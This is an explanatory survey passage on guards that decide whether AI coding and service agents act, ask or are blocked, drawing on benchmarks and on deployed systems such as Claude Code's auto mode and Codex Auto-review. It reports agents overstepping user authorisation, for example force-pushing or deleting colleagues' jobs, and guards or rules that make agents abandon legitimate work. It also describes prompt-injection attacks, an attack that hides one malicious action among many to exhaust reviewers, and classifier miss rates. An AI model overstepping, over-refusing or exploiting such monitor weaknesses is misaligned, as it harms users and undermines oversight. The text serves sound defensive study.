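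When the user's goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it. These corrections keep $s$ high because they leave the disputed choice open, and they keep $M$ low because the user can easily finish the job.

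Blocking looks better if the agent can recover from it. The 20-minute figure for $L$ assumes that the user has to do the work by hand. If a denial with reasons leads the agent to an acceptable alternative, $L$ may be much smaller. Below about 6.3 minutes, blocking is better than asking even the attentive reviewer.

The model also assumes that reviewers never reject an action they want. This assumption matters less, because if they mistakenly rejected 10% of wanted actions, the time lost by asking would rise by 1.9 minutes and the order in the table would stay the same.

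On the other hand, the model underestimates the value of asking because it treats the reviewer's answer as only yes or no, when the user can also explain which branches to delete. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means. Only an answer that supplies the missing fact helps the agent choose a better action.

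A more basic objection is that expected cost should not decide whether some actions are allowed. Suppose an unauthorised phone call has a 5% chance of being unwanted, in which case the user loses 10 minutes. Allowing it loses half a minute on average, while asking takes at least one, so an agent following the model would make the call. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorisation should not be treated as a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. In its framework, an agent that doesn't know whether an external action is authorised can ask for permission but must not carry it out. The agent then compares expected costs only among the remaining responses.

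### Estimating the probabilities

A guard only has to estimate $p$ well enough to tell which side of a threshold it falls on. This is easy when the thresholds are 20% and 80%. When the lower threshold is 0.1%, the guard would need a great many examples to learn to distinguish actions that are unwanted once in 2,000 times from those that are unwanted once in 500.

Language models have struggled with much coarser distinctions. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. When told how accurate such predictions were, GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Without that information, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

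When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as an escalation and gave it more room to reason, the share of its decisions that were optimal under that weighting rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. These are older models, so the figures may not carry over to current ones, but developers would be unwise to assume that a model's default caution matches how they weigh wrong answers against escalations.

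A perfect estimate of $p$ wouldn't be enough to decide whether to ask, because the benefit of asking is $rpH$, which depends equally on $r$. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found a similar problem with agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each run to the same point and tried three options: continuing, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. These cases could not be distinguished by their risk scores, and making the predicted probabilities more accurate did not help. In a separate test on 300 new tasks, they trained a controller on what each option achieved. It handed over less often than a controller that relied on predicted failure (35% against 48% of runs) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The results show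 that it matters whether help would work, as well as how likely failure is, but they don't show how large $r$ is for people, because the helper in this test was a stronger AI model.

A simple rule for when to ask can work better than a sophisticated one that relies on poor estimates. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had a fixed budget of questions with agents that asked whenever the expected gain in certainty exceeded a set cost. At equal expected cost, the budgeted agents earned more reward. Among approved questions, a question's estimated value had no rank correlation with the value a judge assigned it. One likely reason is that the formula measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty rather than how much it would improve the result.

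### When requests wear the reviewer down

The model so far treats each request separately. Alert fatigue means that asking more often lowers the $r$ the guard relies on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into learning to defer. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then tires, and only the cases sent to the expert add to the fatigue.

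In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) estimate an expert's current reliability from whether the expert's recent decisions were correct. They don't assume that reliability follows a particular curve over time, since a radiologist who is tired by noon may recover after lunch. A guard could use this method only if someone later checked which approvals were mistakes, and few users are likely to do that for routine commands.

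Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to guards for coding agents. After $\ell$ requests, the reviewer's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of $C$ requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With $C = 25$, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

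Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and gave each a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. In a simulation, actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically and the others went to a reviewer. A high threshold let dangerous actions run without review, while a low one exhausted the reviewer.

| Capacity $C$ | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the guard sent everything |
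|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer would have stopped all the dangerous ones if the reviewer never tired or made mistakes, but with a reviewer who tired, it was worse than sending 64 to 72% of them.

In the expected-cost model, the expected loss from asking can therefore be far greater than $q$. Suppose a reviewer has just reached capacity and 30 more requests will follow, each with $p = 5\%$ and $H = 1{,}000$. One extra request now lowers $r$ by 0.02 for all 30, which adds $30 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 30$ minutes of expected harm. With the one minute needed to answer the request, the total is 31 minutes, more than the 20 minutes lost by blocking a wanted action. Blocking then has a lower expected loss than asking at any value of $p$.

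An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 both guards were equally vulnerable.

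The simulation can't establish that real reviewers behave this way, because Turan assumed the shape of the decline. The assumed reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. The 20% floor may be generous, as Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At roughly that level, the range in which asking is the best choice disappears. The 125 actions are deliberately difficult and all come from coding, so 64 to 72% is not a sensible target for an ordinary guard. The simulated guard also couldn't block or correct anything. Blocking the most obviously dangerous actions would have saved the reviewer's attention for the others.

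Requests can also delay one another when the person answering them isn't tired. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that ask the same person for information. The person always answers correctly but isn't always available. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask, or continue with other parts of its task. They proved that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal in general, because answering one question delays the others. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

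Turan's data also raise a question about whether $p$ has a single correct value. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly compliant, who each labelled the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from the model's instructions to play different characters. In *DelegationBench*, three computer-science students judged 156 proposed actions, and the majority favored acting in 69 cases and asking for approval in 71. A majority is easy to reach when three people mostly choose between two answers, so these counts don't measure how closely the students agreed.

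Turan's pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called only 45 safe. If real users differ by half as much, a guard tuned to an average user will interrupt some people needlessly and allow actions that others would have stopped.

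## Benchmark tests: what happens to the task after a guard steps in

In the expected-cost model, blocking is attractive mainly when the agent can recover from a denial. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, sets of simulated tasks that software can score. An agent works in a mock online shop or office, often with a language model simulating the customer. The researchers then compare runs with and without a guard.

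### Reasons and bare denials

Sankar and colleagues compared the two kinds of denial. Their guard, LEANGUARD, checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. They used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent works for a shop, an airline or a phone company. Five Qwen models attempted every task in three conditions: no guard, bare denials, and denials that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

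| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Denials without reasons lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Denials with reasons lowered it by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The difference between the two kinds of denial isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.13), so giving reasons may preserve a few points of task success or make no difference.

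Adding reasons to the denials raised task success for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, but lowered it for the largest model (71.2%, against 75.9% with bare denials). The reasons can't explain most of that drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only in the bare-denial condition, its run in the condition with reasons contained no denials. Each task ran once per condition and the simulated customer's replies varied, so the results for single models are noisy, including the gains of the other four.

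The evidence about the agents' behavior is firmer. After a bare denial, agents repeated the same call and were denied again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when the denial gave a reason. Agents given a reason also recovered more often, for instance by looking up the customer's record and then reissuing the call (9.1% of denied actions against 5.5%, p-value 0.02). With either kind of denial, about three quarters of the recovered actions were in runs that completed the task. However, agents failed to recover from more than 90% of denied actions in both conditions, which limits the effect of reasons on overall task success.

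After some denials, the agent had nothing to fix, and the best response was to drop the action. This was true for about a fifth of the 1,613 calls that broke the policy. Of those 1,613 calls, 191 repeated something the agent had already done, and another 153 were prohibited altogether under the policy.

By design, the guard let no forbidden call through. Without it, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented. Even so, bare denials may have caused more task failures than they prevented violations. That would be worthwhile if a violation meant a stolen refund, but not if the agent had merely skipped a lookup.

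Giving a reason for a denial also doesn't help if the agent has no way to get what it lacks. Sankar and colleagues ran a separate test on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The agents could read records but had no permission to change anything and no way to get it. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, even though every denial came with reasons. About half of the lost tasks were medical tasks where the guard would not let the agent register the patient. Most of the others required the agent to make a booking or a trade, send an email or make some other change.

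Telecom tasks in the same test rarely needed changes, and their completion rate held steady (75.1% without the guard, 75.3% with it). The success rate of direct attacks on them fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The large overall drop in completion therefore shows how much blocking reduces completion when there is no way to get permission. A guard that could pause would have let a person approve the legitimate bookings.

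Each of the 45 desktop tasks in *OSGuard* had a safe route to completion, so agents could recover after a guard stepped in. An unguarded agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the best guard, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, or two fewer tasks, but safe completions stayed at 62.2%. Recognizing bad actions was part of the difficulty, since the best guard classified only 79.9% of isolated actions correctly.

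### Separating an attack from the task

Feedback can help more when a harmless task contains a malicious instruction, because the agent can drop the instruction and continue the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* tests a guard called Tri-Guard, which answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse". An "update" returns feedback so the agent can revise its plan, while a "refuse" ends the task. The researchers combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 attack instructions, placing the instructions either in the user's request or in the result of a tool call. The table shows averages across both placements and four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

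| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Runs that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without special training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard (the same model, trained for the job) | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained guard stopped the most attacks, but agents completed no more tasks with it than without a guard, because it usually rejected the whole task along with the attack. Training led the guard to return "update" verdicts, which call for a revision, instead. Task completion more than doubled, but the share of attacks that succeeded also nearly doubled. After 93% of "update" verdicts, the next check returned "proceed" or "refuse" rather than calling for another revision.

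This doesn't isolate the effect of giving the agent a reason, because training changed the guard's judgment as well as its feedback. The attacks also made recovery look unusually valuable. They included instructions to use only the attacker's tool, so an agent that obeyed abandoned the user's task. Stopping the attack could rescue that task, a benefit that denying an action in ordinary work doesn't have.

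*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more mundane errors, such as leaving out a customer number or creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. The guard returns corrective feedback up to twice before it blocks the call permanently. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, adding the guard turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures, raising overall success from 74.0% to 78.8%. Putting safety instructions in the agent's prompt raised the same model's score by only 0.4 points.

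The guard's true rate of damage is probably higher than the very low rate measured. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for Vectara, a company that sells an agent platform, removed scenarios with several equally valid solutions, where a guard is most likely to "correct" a good choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, powered the guard and graded the results, so the guard and the grader may use the same standard for a correct action. The study had no condition in which the guard denied an action without explanation, so it can't show how much the content of the feedback mattered.

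Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the content of a guard's explanations matters by replacing them with irrelevant text. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by 3.5 points out of 100, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. A relevant explanation seems to help the agent complete the task more than it improves safety, which the block can provide by itself. This fits Schneider's proof that notifying a program of a rejected step doesn't widen the range of policies a monitor can enforce.

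### Editing the action

If an agent seldom recovers by itself, the guard could make the correction. LEANGUARD includes a search that does this for tool calls with bad arguments. Given a denied call with arguments $x$, it looks for replacement arguments $x'$ in a list of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ such that

$$\text{EditOK}(x, x') \;\land\; \text{Policy}(x') = \text{allow}$$

The first condition defines which edits preserve the user's intent. The second requires the policy to permit the edited call. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can construct a proof for.

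Lean can prove that an edit satisfies both conditions, but not that EditOK captures what the user wants. EditOK, the candidates and their order are all inputs to the search. Sankar and colleagues let policy authors extend the search with their own rules, but they describe no step at which the user sets EditOK. Presumably the developer who writes the policy would set it, so the proof would guarantee that the edit respects the developer's idea of the user's intent.

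The researchers ran the search on the 1,613 denials they had recorded in τ²-bench. Only 252 came from bad argument values. Most of the rest needed a different tool, an earlier step such as verifying the customer's identity, or the customer's approval. This search only changes arguments, though an edit automaton could in principle insert a missing step. The search found a provable repair for 88 of the 252 cases (35%, or 5% of all denials), typically in two milliseconds.

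The repairs show why the intent condition matters. In 64 cases the search redirected a refund to the original payment method, which many customers would accept. In 18 cases it charged a flight change to a card instead of the travel certificate the agent had proposed. That repair is more doubtful, because some customers would rather keep their old flight than spend money on the change.

The agents never received these repairs, because the search ran after the tasks had ended. In 22 cases an agent later made the same change by itself, and 16 of those runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging but weak evidence for automatic repair, because an agent that found the right change was probably doing better at the task in other ways too.

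A live version would also be limited by LEANGUARD's rule on consent, under which a customer's confirmation covers only the exact action and arguments that the customer saw. If the customer had approved a refund to a gift card, the guard would have to ask again before sending the money elsewhere, which would turn the correction into a pause.

### Passing the check and staying useful

A correction can pass the guard's check and still make the result worse. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) measured this for written answers in *RAIL Guard*, using a system they had built. It scores text from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four models, 426 scored below 7 overall. The researchers tried three ways of fixing those answers, each with up to three attempts, and had a language model rate how useful the results were.

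| Method | Answers that then passed | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | none | 4.70 |
| Original model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Original model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites the answer | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate model passed the check far more often than the other methods, but it was the only one that made the answers clearly less useful. A company that judged its guard by the pass rate alone would therefore choose the method that served users worst. The separate model's pass rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was instructed to satisfy the same eight qualities that the check scores. Revision by the original model kept the answers useful but left 40% of them below the threshold.

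Verma and colleagues also tested tool calls, with 400 scenarios and four models in each condition. Agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs without a guard and in 7.7% when a guard checked each call first. Letting agents revise their blocked calls lowered the rate to 7.1%, but this further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). Task completion barely changed.

This is a weak test of revision. Agents tried to revise a plan only 31 times in 1,600 runs, so even if every attempt had prevented an unsafe action, the rate of unsafe actions could have fallen by only 1.9 percentage points. The agent never switched to a different unsafe call in those 31 attempts, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The result gives no reason to expect revision to add safety, but it can't rule out a benefit where agents revise more often.

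None of these experiments gave an agent a guard's edit of a tool call partway through a task. They show that software can often find an edit that the policy permits, but not whether the agent would then finish the task.

### When a guard costs more than it saves

Zhao and colleagues studied guards that use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before it runs, including risks that may appear several steps later. In the strictest setting, the guard checks every eligible action, blocks those with a bad forecast and has the agent propose another. The researchers compared this setting with an agent running without forecasts on two benchmarks, one of office-style digital workflows and one of simulated household tasks.

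| Agent | Safety score, digital workflows | Task completion score, digital workflows | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard improved the safety score of all four agents on digital workflows, but two of them completed noticeably less of their tasks. On household tasks, only one agent finished the job with all its safety checks confirmed more often with the guard than without it. The average number of tokens (units of text) the models processed per task rose 6.3-fold on digital workflows and 3.2-fold on household tasks.

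Better forecasts might not be enough to fix this, because knowing what one action will do doesn't prevent a violation several steps later. In one variant, the researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital workflows, the safety score was 84.7 and the completion score 78.3, no better than with ordinary forecasts.

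This kind of guard is expensive because it queries a large model repeatedly and makes the agent revise. Cheaper designs exist. Dai and Wang (2027) report in *AgentGuard* that their system raises running costs by only 2.5%. It adds relevant rules to the agent's instructions, such as not weakening a failing test unless the user asked for a change to the test. It never intercepts an action, so it isn't a guard in the usual sense. Dai and Wang derived 15 sets of rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents.

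In a test of the rules, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 new coding tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task mixed legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% without the rules to 26.7% with them, and the share that were completely successful rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. A run was completely successful if the agent handled the problem correctly, did all the legitimate work that was still possible and behaved properly throughout.

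But the rules also made the agent give up too easily. Reviewers judged that the rules caused a loss of legitimate work in 55 of the 300 runs. In 29 of these, the rules also prevented something bad. In 25, they brought no benefit, and in the remaining run they also created a new safety problem. In another 100 runs, the rules improved safety without any loss of work. The reviewers could see which runs used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

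For these tasks, intervention was clearly worthwhile. There is less to gain in ordinary work, where most tasks contain no planted problem. The rules improved safety in 129 of 300 runs (43%) but caused legitimate work to be lost in 18%. If they caused losses at the same rate in trouble-free tasks, losses would outnumber gains once fewer than about 43% of tasks contained a problem. The loss rate in trouble-free tasks is probably lower because fewer rules would apply, but the experiment didn't include any such tasks.

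### Deciding when to ask

A guard that knew when to ask could avoid many of these losses. *SAFETY SENTRY* trains a small model for this job. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, it judges each action in context instead of applying one rule to every use of a tool. The model assigns probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ to the verdicts execute, ask and refuse. The guard then applies the first line that fits:

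$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if } p_R \ge \max(p_E, p_A) \\[2pt] \text{execute} & \text{if } \dfrac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \ge \tau \\[4pt] \text{ask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The operator can adjust the threshold $\tau$ without retraining the model. Suppose the probabilities are 55% for execute, 25% for ask and 20% for refuse. Refuse isn't the most likely verdict, so the guard divides the probability of execute by the combined probability of execute and ask, which gives $0.55/0.80 \approx 0.69$. At the threshold of 0.68 used in the main test, the action runs. At 0.78, the guard asks. The value that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

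Changing this guard's threshold moves only the boundary between executing an action and asking a reviewer about it. In the expected-cost model, an unreliable reviewer is a reason to ask about fewer actions, both by letting more low-risk ones run and by blocking more high-risk ones. An operator of this guard can't use the threshold to block more, so the only way to send an exhausted reviewer fewer requests is to let more actions run.

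The researchers drew their 9,203 examples from five public benchmarks and from agents working in real office software filled with invented data. Two language models labeled the examples, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The guard chose the right verdict for 91.0% of the test set. It asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed (over-asking) and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about (under-asking).

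The best general-purpose models, given only written instructions, reached 70 to 73% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 72.7%, with 13.5% over-asking and 14.8% under-asking. Stronger models have appeared since. The comparison also favored the trained guard, which had learned from thousands of examples how these researchers decided when an agent should ask and when it should execute. On an email service left out of the training data, the guard's accuracy fell to 85.4%, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.8%. Much of the 18-point gap therefore probably reflected the guard's familiarity with the services and the labels.

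Even an over-asking rate of 5% can produce many needless requests in ordinary work, where a much smaller share of actions is risky than in the test set. Only 38% of the test examples were actions that the guard should simply execute. If an agent instead proposed 1,000 actions, of which 990 were fine and 10 called for a question, a guard with the main test's error rates would make about 50 needless requests. It would make at most 10 useful ones, so the user would see at least five needless requests for every useful one. On the unfamiliar email service, where over-asking rose to 16.5%, the guard would make about 163 needless requests.

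Users also differ in what they want a guard to ask about. The researchers wrote short profiles of users, such as a cautious one who wants to confirm anything irreversible and a permissive one who has approved routine work in advance. They selected cases in which adding a profile changed the correct verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 72.5% of these cases without the profile but only 56.5% with it. The trained guard was right in 88.4% without the profile and 87.0% with it. A guard can evidently learn to follow stated preferences, at least when the profile explicitly mentions the relevant action, but most users have never written such a profile.

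No user answered the guard's questions in these tests, so the results show how well the guard chose when to ask, but not whether the answers would have been right.

### The user whom benchmarks leave out

The other benchmarks have a similar gap. A simulated customer doesn't get annoyed by a third request or discover a wrong charge a week later. The agents in the Tri-Guard tests had instructions not to ask the user anything. Naik and colleagues removed the scenarios with several valid solutions because they made scoring unstable. In those scenarios, the user's preference often decides which solution is best.

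This matters most for corrections. Suppose a customer asks to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate that expires next month. The policy forbids this, so the guard charges the customer's card instead. A benchmark that checks only whether the payment obeys the policy and the customer gets the new flight would count this as a success. But the customer has spent money on a change that was worth making only with the certificate, and will soon lose the certificate too. A benchmark could detect such failures by showing real people the original request and asking whether they would have preferred the correction, a block or a question.

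## Deployed coding agents: design, error rates and usage records

Benchmarks leave out the user, but the companies that sell coding agents record what their users approve, reject and switch off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all worried that people were approving requests with too little thought, and each now offers a mode in which a language model answers most requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. According to the Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start every interactive terminal session in auto mode unless a setting changes this.

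### How auto mode replaces the approval request

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead.

Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code always allows tools that only read or search, and anything the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. It suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything unchecked. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review them with version control, which stores earlier versions of their code.

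The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. It starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

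The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing things that belong to other people. It also judges what the user authorised. Its instructions are to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reasons and looks for another way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, as in an automated script, it ends the run. Auto mode therefore replaces most pauses for approval with denials and keeps the pause as a fallback.

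By August 2026 Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. It covers sending code or passwords to outside parties, and companies can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that it created the branch it is trying to delete. It removes the results because an attacker can plant instructions in them. A separate program scans each result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

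Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of real oversteps when it was also given explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The restriction removes information the classifier sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or made it up, and may be unable to determine whose job it is. Anthropic has since restored some context. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the user's machine.

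### Codex and Kiro

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. The agent has to request approval to cross this boundary, and a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give the example of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and a reviewing agent checked the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

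The reviewing agent sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically reads tool results and the main agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns job abc123. This access also exposes it to planted text and the main agent's own arguments. In OpenAI's tests, people and AI systems posing as attackers misled it into approving some commands.

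Codex also lets the user pick a recently denied action from a list and approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewing agent sees this approval but still checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

Amazon's Kiro comes closest to the three-way rule of the expected-cost model. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a feature that applies the user's own rules first and uses a language model for whatever they don't cover. The model runs actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. If the model blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro asks the user to decide and explains why. The feature is off by default.

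In a week of use inside Amazon, the guard's rules settled about 70% of actions and its model reviewed the other 30%. The model blocked under 1% of the actions it reviewed and asked the user about roughly 2%, so users saw requests for about 0.6% of all actions. In an earlier week without the guard, Kiro had asked for approval on 15.8% of tool calls and users had rejected 2.9% of those requests, or about 0.5% of all calls. The guard now blocks or asks about up to 0.9% of actions, which could be almost twice the rate at which users used to reject them. Giri and Raina report no error rates, so it isn't clear whether the guard stops the actions that users would have rejected.

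### Error rates in the companies' own tests

In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether it reduces the expected loss depends on how rare oversteps are. Suppose an unwanted action wastes 1,000 minutes, as in the earlier example, and a false alarm wastes 20. The second stage then reduces the expected loss if fewer than about 1 in 65 checked actions are oversteps. Anthropic reports, however, that a false alarm usually leads to just one retry by the agent. If that wastes one minute, the threshold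 falls to about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic doesn't give the actual proportion of oversteps.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The figure may also be too low for oversteps in general. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to spot too.

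In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes waiting for review), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that was a net improvement.

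Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about the project. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results are good evidence that the classifier has improved against attacks, but they don't update the 17% figure, which concerns agents that go too far while trying to help. Anthropic's August account gives no new figure for those cases.

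OpenAI's reviewing agent denied 90.3% of synthetic oversteps, so it missed about 10%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's guard. The two rates don't show which guard is more accurate, because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic's came from real sessions.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex's Auto-review, using 72 attacks tried ten times each. The attacks were instructions hidden in material that the agent read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the models. With no guard, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to stop, while Auto-review stopped about two thirds of those that would have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

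Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but describes an attack that he doubts any version of it could catch. A malicious package tells the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them secretly sends out the user's data. The command looks like ordinary setup, so a guard that reads only the command has little basis for blocking it.

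### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Some requests name the exact item, while others are vague, such as one about "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, where some of the jobs belong to colleagues. An answer key lists what the agent may act on for each request.

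The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something off-limits. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%.

| Changes | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 exempt file edits | 100% | none |

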